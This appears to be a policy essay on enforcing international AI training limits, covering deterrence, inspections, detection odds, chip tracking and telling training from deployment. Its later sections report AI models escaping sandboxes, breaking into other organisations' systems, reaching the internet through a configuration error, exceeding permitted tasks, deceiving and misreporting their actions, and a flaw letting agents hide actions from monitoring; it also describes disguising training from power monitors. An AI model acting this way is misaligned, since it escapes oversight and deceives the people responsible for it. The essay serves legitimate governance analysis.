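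A government can reduce the number of false alarms by demanding stronger evidence. If the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 per cent a quarter, the average over ten years falls to 0.4 steps, and the chance of none rises to about two in three. But stronger evidence takes longer to gather, which lengthens the detection lag. Whether the longer lag is worth accepting depends on e. In the earlier example, a patient government could wait for years if the violator's edge stayed constant, but not if the edge grew during the wait.

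Around 1990, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke studied a similar problem in arms races, which they treated as tacit bargaining. Governments bargain through what they build, but their intelligence about each other is imperfect, so one may respond to something the other never did. More recently, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit on how strong players' incentives can be, given their patience, the precision of their monitoring and how much their payoffs vary while they cooperate. A government must therefore have some idea of how patient the other side is to judge how much monitoring an agreement needs.

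Poor monitoring harms cooperation most in the game where cooperation can only rise. Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, shows that even an arbitrarily small amount of smooth noise makes both players contribute nothing for ever. "Smooth" means that a slightly smaller contribution only slightly changes what the other player is likely to see. A plausible intuition is that, as the increases become tiny, players have less and less left to withhold from a cheat, while a small shortfall still benefits the cheat and is hard to distinguish from noise.

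This result probably carries over to AI limits only in part. A government that suspects a forbidden run can train a model of its own as well as refuse to go further. Evidence of a large run may also come in lumps rather than as smooth noise, for instance when an informer reveals a hidden data centre. A small overrun by a declared data centre is closer to Guéron's case. In the laboratory, Lee and colleagues found that imperfect monitoring reduced contributions by making it harder for people to cooperate on condition that others did. The reduction persisted as the game continued, but it was milder than the complete failure in the theory.

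### The case for small steps

The basic game gives only limited support for starting with a modest limit and tightening it as trust grows. If a limit is half as ambitious, both the gain from breaking it and the loss from the race that follows might be half as large. The formula then divides 1 by 2 instead of 2 by 4, so the patience needed is still 0.5.

Small steps help if the lasting edge shrinks faster than the step. In the table, an edge of 2 made deterrence impossible. Suppose a breach half as large leaves an edge only a quarter as large, or 0.5. The condition becomes 1/(2 − 0.5), or 0.67, and a reasonably patient government would comply. Thresholds in capability could produce this pattern, since a slightly larger model may reach none of them while a much larger one reaches several. Small steps also reduce the harm from each false alarm, provided the response is as small as the suspected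 breach.

Even under a modest limit, breaches can be large, because a government that has decided to cheat can exceed a cap tenfold as easily as it can double it, if it has the chips. Frequent checks do more to contain a breach, since a run that must evade monthly inspections will probably not get as far as one that must evade yearly ones. Experiments on climate bargaining suggest something similar. In *More Frequent Commitments Promote Cooperation, Ratcheting Does Not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) compared a design with more frequent rounds of commitments to one that copied the Paris Agreement's rule that commitments may only become more ambitious. More frequent rounds let people build up cooperation at less risk. The Paris rule made them more cautious, because they wanted to protect themselves from free riders.

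Other experiments give more support to gradual targets. In *One Step at a Time*, groups had to reach a required level of contributions to a public project. They were better at meeting a high requirement when the organisers raised it slowly than when it started high or jumped there after a few rounds. But this was a coordination game, in which each person is willing to contribute if everybody else does. That resembles two governments that both want a limit and are afraid of being alone in keeping it. The result is much weaker evidence about a government that would prefer to cheat.

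The order of the steps creates a difficulty for AI that these experiments lack. People who start with low contributions can raise them later and lose only time. If two countries start with a loose limit on training, the models they build under it will still exist after they tighten it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to start with a strict limit and relax it by agreement, because the parties can always train a larger model next year. Trust is a reason to do the opposite, since a strict limit requires the most of both governments when they have the least reason to rely on each other. One compromise would be to limit growth, for example by letting the largest run increase by half in one year and by a quarter in the next. The first step would then require little of either government while also allowing little irreversible progress.

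Hardware is a better fit for the game that Lockwood and Thomas describe. A state that dismantles chips or ships them abroad cannot quickly get them back, so it would be unwise to give them all up at once. The two countries could reduce their stocks in matching instalments, with each holding back its next instalment if the other fell behind. The prospect of further instalments would give each country a reason to keep reducing, even though neither could threaten to take back earlier ones.

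These models leave out several things that would matter between the United States and China. Lockwood and Thomas acknowledge that their players are identical and that each has only one thing to decide. A country that is ahead in AI and one that is behind would have different payoffs, and the same breach might give the first a large advantage and the second almost none, or the reverse. A government can also ask about a suspicious data centre before it responds, which no player in these games can do, and it can respond through trade or diplomacy without changing its own training runs. Governments also change, and one that plans for the long term may be replaced by one that does not.

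The ratchet is somewhat less rigid than it looks in the illustration, because on the estimates already given, developers who kept to the original limit could match a run twice the size after about seven and a half to 20 months. Two false alarms that each doubled the limit would therefore bring later models forward by roughly 15 to 40 months in all.

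## If matching is not enough, should the response be larger or earlier?

A matched response fails when the violator's lead grows before the rival can respond, as in the invented example of a four-month lead that grew to seven. The rival could close the gap with a training run that adds seven months of progress. But the violator could then accuse it of a new breach, and both countries would end up further above the limit. People who doubt that matching can work have mostly proposed stopping the forbidden project, by threatening to disable it or by catching it before it produces a model.

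### Threats to disable a project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that no great power would let a rival be the only one with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that controlled such a system could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it would endanger them all. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attack. The actions they describe range from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, military strikes on data centres, although they think strikes would probably be unnecessary.

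MAIM does not depend on a treaty, and its trigger is a bid for dominance. A country could make such a bid without having agreed to any limit, or break a limit without coming near dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in treaties alone. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and keep developing them, and that some states would renege without the threat of force. The INF Treaty is some evidence against so general a claim. Even by the American account, Russia kept to the ban for about twenty years, while each side relied on inspections and its own ability to rebuild.

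*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that includes the threat of force and is meant as an illustration for negotiators. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. A government that suspected a breach would first ask the other side for an explanation, due within five days. It could then ask a council, made up at first of the United States and China, for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions.

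As a last resort, a government with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or destroy its hardware, provided that the action was necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its purpose, its target and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

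The draft's council decides by consensus, so if the United States or China were accused, it could block both the inspection of its own site and the finding that it had broken the rules. Its rival would then have to decide on its own authority whether to use sanctions or force. A government also seems unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate just after a foreign power has destroyed one of its data centres.

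An attack on the data centre prevents the irreversible gain only if it comes before the training run ends, so this remedy needs early detection too. If the developer has already finished the model and copied it, the attack destroys chips that could have run thousands of instances, but the weights may survive elsewhere.

### Would the violator believe the threat?

A severe threat can deter less than a mild one if the violator doubts it will be carried out. Suppose a breach is worth 5 points to the violator. If it would lose 10 points from sanctions and thinks them 60 per cent likely, its expected loss is 6, so it complies. If it would lose 100 points from a military strike but thinks a strike only 3 per cent likely, its expected loss is 3, so it cheats. These numbers are invented, but a government probably would doubt that its rival would risk a war over a training run at twice the permitted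 size.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that MAIM has about a 25 per cent chance of working even in the extreme case. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the country that might attack, and notes that the roles could be reversed. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of three steps. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70 per cent). China must then act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

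The figures are one analyst's judgement about a race to superintelligence. An ordinary breach of a training cap would rarely make China fear for its independence, so it should be much less likely to provoke an effective attack.

One objection to MAIM that Delaney discusses is that AI progress has no obvious point at which an attack becomes justified, so a state could enlarge its training runs little by little and never give its rival a clear occasion to attack. A possible answer is that vague threats can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and Russia is presumably more cautious as a result. A treaty with a numerical cap would remove much of this vagueness, but a would-be violator would then know how far it could go without breaking the rules.

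China has also issued many "final warnings" that led to little, so American officials might take a real one for a bluff. Delaney suggests that China could show it was serious by starting with minor actions and gradually escalating. But this takes time, and if the violator's lead is compounding, the delay makes the eventual response less effective.

The most serious objection is the risk of war. Data centres are so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that an attack on them could look like the start of a larger one. Delaney replies that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy in AI, and that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own development, which would make a settlement easier. Both replies depend on leaders having time to think and not feeling humiliated, and Delaney acknowledges that hawks might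 win the argument in Washington.

The precedents are not encouraging for two great powers. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025, but say that precedents show only that such measures are feasible. Neither country had nuclear weapons. In Iran, inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium after the attacks, so other governments knew less about the programme than before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer parallel, the American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

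### Acting on a false alarm

An attack is also a poor response to uncertain evidence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a guest commentary on MAIM, gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. American analysts might read this as a rush to build superintelligence, and their government might sabotage a harmless project. Analysts could also miss a real advance if it came from a better algorithm, since they usually watch chips and data centres. The commentary points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

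Such uncertainty could make each side want to strike first. If a government thinks its rival is about to attack out of a mistaken fear, it has a reason to attack first, and the rival can reason the same way.

Even good monitors would raise many false alarms if real breaches were rare. Suppose monitors examine 1,000 suspicious sites, 50 of which are hiding a forbidden run. They detect nine in ten of the real runs and wrongly report a run at one in ten of the innocent sites. They will report 45 real runs and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of their reports will be wrong. A government could tolerate this error rate if each report led to an inspection, but not if each led to an attack.

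To address this problem, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on what each kind of hostile action would mean, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only serves consumers. They suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. AI Frontiers objects that these tools do not exist yet and may come too late.

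Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the very highest level of computer security at AI companies, because rivals who could see what the companies were doing would be less likely to resort to bombs. But weaker security would make weights easier to steal, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep those from terrorists.

### The case for having no agreement

Some critics conclude that governments should not attempt limits at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States.

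They think inspectors could do little about this, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. In their view, what matters is computing time, weights, engineers and electricity, and none of these is suitable for inspections or ceilings. They accept that controlling the spread of the most advanced systems is extremely important, but believe that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one".

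Their point about the courts matters for matched responses. If an American law enforced the limit, the president might need new legislation before American companies could answer a Chinese breach. Congress could prevent this delay by writing the original law so that the limit is suspended once the government finds a breach, but this would not help with undetected breaches.

Dodge and Hochberg expect a limit to favour China, whereas Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, doubts that China would accept a stronger agreement while it believes it can catch up. Both could be right if China would sign only because it expected to cheat undetected. The dispute therefore depends largely on verification, and Dodge and Hochberg overstate how hard that is. Inspectors cannot tell from a model how its owner will use it, as Dodge and Hochberg say, but a training cap does not require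 them to, and large data centres are visible from space. They also recommend slowing adversaries by controlling chip-making tools and advanced packaging. If governments can track this equipment well enough to withhold it, they should be able to track some of the chips it produces.

According to a note to the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section on the state of AI, which contains the argument about verification, and the authors edited it. This does not make the argument wrong, but the section's claim about inspections rests more on assertion than on evidence about what monitors can detect.

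### Catching a run before it ends

Daley, quoted earlier as complaining that a late discovery is only information, proposes a different remedy. Governments would declare large runs in advance, monitor them as they happen, let inspectors quickly challenge suspicious activity, and agree beforehand on what will happen to a violator.

A breach is easier to recognise if governments must declare large runs in advance. A 12-week run planned at twice the cap does not exceed the cap until the end of the sixth week. If the agreement limited only the size of a run, inspectors who found it in the third week would have to guess how long the owner meant to continue. If the agreement also required declaration, an undeclared run would be a breach from the first day, and inspectors would only need to check whether it was on the list. Scher and colleagues would require declaration above 10²² operations, a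 hundredth of the cap. The 12-week run would pass that point within half a day.

Versions of the draft differ on what happens after a declaration. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the developer hands over its code and an estimate of the compute, and training cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. Another version, *Article IV* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, treats 30 days of silence from an international agency as approval, though the agency can extend its review. Requiring written approval would let either government hold up the other's research for bad reasons. Approval by silence would avoid that, but it might let a dangerous run through if the agency were overworked.

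The two versions also treat secrets differently. Scher and colleagues would have the monitoring body share everything it receives with the United States and China, so that both could check compliance themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* would have the agency keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, which would better protect commercial and military secrets but require each government to trust the agency.

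During a declared run, both versions allow inspectors to take checkpoints of the model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. A pause is reversible because the developer can resume from the last checkpoint if the alarm was false, and a week's interruption adds about 8 per cent to a 12-week schedule. Inspectors could therefore pause a run on evidence far too weak to justify a matching run, let alone an attack. This eases the dilemma that compounding and irreversibility create together, because the government can act both early and reversibly.

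A pause order works only on a training run that inspectors know about. The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, but even 24 hours' notice leaves time to send a copy of the model elsewhere, since one terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors who arrived the next day could still stop the training and prove that it had taken place, and any copy that had left the site would be of an unfinished model.

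### How often would monitors catch it?

Suppose a forbidden run takes 12 weeks and monitors have a 10 per cent chance of detecting it each week. The chance that they miss it every week is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 per cent, so they catch it before it ends about 72 per cent of the time. If the weekly chance is 20 per cent, they catch it about 93 per cent of the time. The table, which also uses invented inputs, shows how these chances change if the run is shorter, or if the other government needs three weeks after detection to confirm the breach and stop the run.

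| Weekly chance of detection | Caught during a 12-week run | Caught with three weeks to spare | Caught during a 4-week run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 37% | 19% |
| 10% | 72% | 61% | 34% |
| 20% | 93% | 87% | 59% |

Three weeks would be a quick response. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the request for an explanation and the notice of an inspection would together take up to six days, and the council would need time to decide. Bethe's panel needed months to assess the Soviet nuclear tests.

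The table assumes that each week brings an independent chance of detection, which is probably too optimistic. A site that is well hidden in the first week is likely to be well hidden in the twelfth. Suppose monitors have a 20 per cent weekly chance of finding half of all hidden runs and no chance of finding the other half. The average is still 10 per cent a week, but over twelve weeks they catch only 47 per cent of the runs instead of 72. Several independent sources of evidence, such as satellites, electricity records and informers, are therefore more useful than a single source improved to the same average.

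Catching most runs in time would also reduce the incentive to start one. In the earlier game, a lasting edge of 2 points made deterrence impossible. If the violator has a 72 per cent chance of losing the model and the whole edge, the expected edge falls to about 0.56, and a government with a discount factor above about 0.58 would comply. In practice the violator would keep some of its edge, since a run at twice the cap that inspectors stop in the ninth week has already used one and a half times the permitted compute.

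### Where the search breaks down

All of this becomes harder as training needs less compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines the enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which a given enforcement method stops working. It divides enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips in known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. The first two should still work fairly well as the threshold falls, but the third is the weak point. Inspectors can watch each chip in a known site and cut the power if in doubt, and new AI chips come from only a handful of factories.

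A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one analysis of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above ten megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can still find most sites down to about 10,000 chips if the owner doesn't try to hide them, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner does. The 10,000-chip figure rests on the satellite analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

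These estimates help show which caps monitors could enforce. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach various caps in 12 weeks at half that speed, with a rough judgement of whether monitors would find the site.

| Cap (operations) | H100 chips needed | Would monitors find an undeclared site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 280 | Probably not from its appearance |
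| 10²⁵ | 2,800 | Doubtful |
| 10²⁶ | 28,000 | Probably, unless the owner hid it |
| 10²⁷ | 280,000 | Very probably, since a site this large is hard to hide |

The strictest cap is the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴, while two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it at 10²⁷. A violator could train a model above the lower cap in a building that would go unnoticed from the air. Besides using satellites, Scher and colleagues would require governments to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. They would also protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum, and use sales records to trace existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can already be traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million,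 which is still enough for thousands of small hidden sites.

A looser cap would not stay enforceable for long, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 280,000 chips running for 12 weeks. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a violator will need only 10,000 chips in about three years, and monitors will start to miss sites that small even when nobody has hidden them. If it falls 60-fold each year, the rate estimated for developers who follow an existing leader, a violator will need only 10,000 chips in about ten months. The parties would then have to lower the cap to a level that monitors could not enforce, or stop covering the ability.

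Scher and colleagues would try to slow this decline by banning research into better training methods and, as Barnett also suggests, keeping track of researchers. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They admit that the research ban would be much harder to verify than a cap on compute, because a small group with ordinary computers might develop a completely new approach.

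Closer monitoring of chips is the other way to keep finding smaller runs, but Daley warns that it could make an agreement harder to reach. Records of chip use can reveal how fast a country could expand its computing in a crisis, where its shortages are and which sites do military work. A government that fears this exposure will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement there can then use the uncertainty to demand more access. Better analysis of the records helps monitors find breaches, but it also helps spies draw conclusions from them.

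Daley's partial answer is to design monitoring systems that report only whether a site is complying, and to let the inspected country check what the systems have collected. Researchers have done this in six limited tasks, but not against a determined state. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect explosions. Daley wants AI laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to begin similar tests now, in much shorter cycles, before negotiators commit to positions.

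## Could a state respond through deployment instead of training?

If a government discovers a forbidden model too late to stop its training, training an equivalent would leave two permanent models instead of one. The government could instead respond by changing how it uses AI, in either of two ways that are easy to confuse.

The government could train a matching model and keep it locked away unless the violator exploits its own. Or it could keep to the training limit but deploy its existing, permitted models more widely than the agreement allows, then cut back once the violator complies again.

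Few researchers have examined either idea. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, but leave open how to make a response proportionate to the violation. The closest evidence comes from AI companies that held models back in 2026 for their own reasons, and from experiments on monitoring chips.

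### A model held in reserve

A reserve model should deter somewhat as a missile in a silo does. If the violator uses its forbidden model to attack networks, for example, it knows that its rival can soon do the same. A reserve as capable as the violator's model could cancel the violator's advantage completely, but only once the responder starts using it. If the violator's model speeds up its research by a third, the responder falls another four months behind for every year it leaves its own model unused, even though it has paid for a complete training run. Using the model would stop the responder from falling further behind, but the reserve would then be an ordinary matched response that came late.

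A rival would have good reason to treat a reserve model as one already in use, because it might be deployed quickly. OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. According to the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, subscribers to ChatGPT's main paid plans would get it "over the coming days". OpenAI had presumably prepared for the launch, and an untested model might take longer to bring into service. But an intelligence agency would need far fewer copies than ChatGPT does.

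A reserve model is also worth stealing, even if its owner has never used it. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days to get out. Anthropic uses such limits (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026), but they don't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive.

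### What companies kept when they held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company made this decision for safety reasons, not in retaliation. Internal tests had shown that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

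OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the network that later stages of training refine, for further training. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether the new model was built from the old weights. Either way, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra prevented any harm it might have done in customers' hands, but OpenAI's staff kept what they had learned from building it. A rival government would have seen OpenAI cancel one product and soon release a better one.

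The year's pauses in training were also safety decisions. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic also paused training after its models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had largely restarted by September, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

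OpenAI stopped again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause covered internal use as well as training and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company could lift it at will because it still had its weights, data and chips. A pause is therefore fully reversible, but for the same reason it would give a rival little lasting reassurance.

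The September pause also seems to have had exceptions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of its own sandboxes, then fixed the flaws they found before training resumed. This was a sensible precaution, but a government that had promised to leave a model idle could justify a good deal of use as safety testing.

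Outsiders would struggle to check such a promise. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, review its internal systems. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Inspectors from a rival state would probably get less access than these invited reviewers.

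### Unreleased does not mean unused

An agreement that defines "deployment" as release to customers could fail, because a state can declare an unreleased model undeployed and still use it every day for research or intelligence work.

Companies already use unreleased models internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the November release, has a separate section on internal deployment. According to the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI had been using the new models internally under controls similar to those for customers. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had released externally to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether unreleased models reached it earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which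 suggests that the bar for internal use can be lower.

If leads compound, internal use is the kind of deployment that matters most, because research like the work Claude does at Anthropic does not require a public release.

A promise to leave a reserve model unused would therefore have to cover every use, and a rival would struggle to check it, because a few chips at an unknown site can run a copy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could then replay the recorded requests elsewhere to check that the declared model had produced the answers. The paper acknowledges that the device would not directly prevent hidden work inside the data centre, although it would make the results harder to smuggle out. If the hidden work were research on a successor, the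 results might not need to leave until the successor was ready. The device would also not detect a copy in another building.

The two governments might encrypt the reserve model and split the key so that neither could use it alone. But the responder would then need the violator's half of the key to use the model against the violator. A neutral keyholder would remove that problem, but nobody could prove the responder had not copied the weights before encrypting them.

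Training a matching model and holding it in reserve is a poor response, because the responder breaks the training limit permanently and falls further behind if it keeps its promise not to use the model. It gains only speed. A government could instead prepare a matching run without starting it, by collecting the data, testing the code at a permitted scale and setting aside the chips. It would then need perhaps 12 weeks to produce the same model, without breaking the limit in the meantime. Training the reserve model early is worthwhile only if the violator could do decisive damage within those 12 weeks.

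### Working permitted models harder

A government can relax a limit on deployment only if the agreement contains one. Negotiators could, for example, cap the share of each country's AI chips that may run automated research, or the number of chips that its armed forces may use for AI. Both countries would give up some useful work in normal years, so a limit that existed only to be relaxed would be hard to justify. The limit also should not protect the public from accidents. A government that answered a foreign breach by suspending a rule that people must closely supervise AI agents, for instance, would mainly endanger its own citizens.

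Governments can quickly tighten and loosen limits on how AI models are used, at least when companies run the models on their own servers. In 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's release of its Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The episode shows that a government can impose such a limit and lift it within weeks, although Washington was regulating its own companies rather than responding to a Chinese breach.

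Whether more use of an old model can make up for a better new one depends on the task. In the earlier example of a 32-step cyberattack, a model with 95 per cent reliability per step succeeded far less often than one with 99 per cent. But if the weaker model makes six attempts, it has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, the same as the stronger model has in a single attempt. The responder could therefore match the violator by using roughly six times as much compute. A model with 90 per cent reliability would need about 37 attempts, and a model that could not do one of the steps would fail however often it tried. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which overstates the weaker model's chances. The same weakness might stop it every time, and its failures could alert the defenders.

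A state could also offset the violator's gain by using more compute to run AI researchers. As an invented example, suppose that research speed is proportional to that compute raised to the power of 0.4. Doubling the compute would then speed up research by about 32 per cent, roughly keeping pace if the forbidden model sped up the violator's research by a third. The speedup would be smaller if the extra AI researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

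However, the responder keeps the results of faster research after it reimposes the limit. Six months at that speed would bring almost two extra months of progress, so the two countries would not return to where they had been. Other uses have less lasting effects. If a government lets its armed forces run more AI analysis of satellite images, for example, most of the benefit ends when the analysis does. But the violator's gain may last, in which case a temporary benefit would offset it only for a while.

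A temporary response can still deter a breach if it lasts long enough. In the earlier game, a violator gained 2 points in the round when it cheated. Suppose it also keeps an edge in every later round, even after both sides return to the agreement, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how many rounds the response must last before cheating stops being worthwhile. One column assumes the violator loses 2 points in each round of the response, as much as it would in an open race, and the other assumes it loses 1 point.

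| Lasting edge (points a round) | Response costs violator 2 points a round | Response costs violator 1 point a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
| 0.5 | 5 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 1 | 9 rounds | No length is enough |

For example, if the violator has an edge of half a point and the response costs it 2 points a round, it gains 2 points at once and 4.5 from the edge, or 6.5 in total, in today's terms. Five rounds of the response would outweigh that gain by costing it about 7.4 points, but four would cost it only 6.2. The column for 1 point is probably more realistic, and even that may overstate the cost, because a country that uses its own models more does not directly harm its rival. A deployment response on its own would therefore deter a violator only if the lasting edge were small.

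### When extra use becomes permanent

A deployment response must not include publishing a model's weights, since nobody could withdraw them. This restriction would matter most to China, which has made openly available models central to its AI strategy. If China answered an American breach by letting its companies publish models that the agreement had kept closed, the response would be as permanent as a training run, and its effects would spread much further.

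Even if a model stays on its owner's servers, competitors can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, White House officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about it, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI strengthened GPT-6.2's protections against unauthorised distillation, thezvi reports. If the United States answered a Chinese breach by offering its best models more widely, it could help the violator. A response limited to government users would avoid most of this risk.

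Customers can also make a response hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the older model to paying users within days. A hospital that had reorganised its work around an AI service would have a much stronger complaint, and its government might be reluctant to cut it off just because a foreign country had returned to compliance. If the government announced an end date at the start, customers would be less likely to depend on the service.

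Some uses have permanent effects from the first day. If a state responded by allowing more cyberattacks, for example, it would keep whatever it had stolen even after it reimposed the limit.

### Can a rival tell use from training?

A responder that promises only to use its existing models more must be able to show that it is not training new ones. This is difficult because most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes. Training is also easier to hide within a larger deployment. Suppose a country runs 100,000 H100 chips on permitted services and secretly diverts 5 per cent of them to training. In 12 weeks at half speed, those 5,000 chips could perform about 18 times the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

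*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists the division of compute between training and use as something inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep running services such as ChatGPT, and suggest limiting the speed of the connections between chips so that the same hardware could not do large training runs.

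The limit works because training a model needs far more communication than using it. During a large training run, many copies of the model process different data and exchange corrections to all their weights every few seconds. Copies that answer users do not need to communicate with one another. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each group of chips must send and receive more than 100 gigabytes a second during training. A group of 72 chips answering users needs about a megabyte a second.

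They tested the idea on four chips in two linked machines. Training sent at least a gigabyte a second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about ten kilobytes. Once the model had loaded, a cap of one megabyte a second allowed all the permitted work they tried, although generating images came close to the cap at 0.7 megabytes. They also tried a training method that exchanges corrections only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the occasional bursts were still easy to spot.

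The prototype has serious limits. Its software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily fake the readings. The cap also does not distinguish between models, so it would not help prove that a reserve model was idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could split a large training run among several innocent-looking data centres. The most important gap is reinforcement learning, which mostly involves running the model and needs much less communication than basic training. A responder might therefore improve a permitted model a good deal without exceeding the cap, using the kind of training that OpenAI paused in September.

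Inspectors could also measure electricity use, which doesn't require them to trust the operator's software. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and lighter communication, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. In simulations, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise, drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but at least 87 per cent of such runs were still detectable over a whole day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. The study had no measurements from a real data centre, and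 other work with a regular rhythm could also trigger the alarm.

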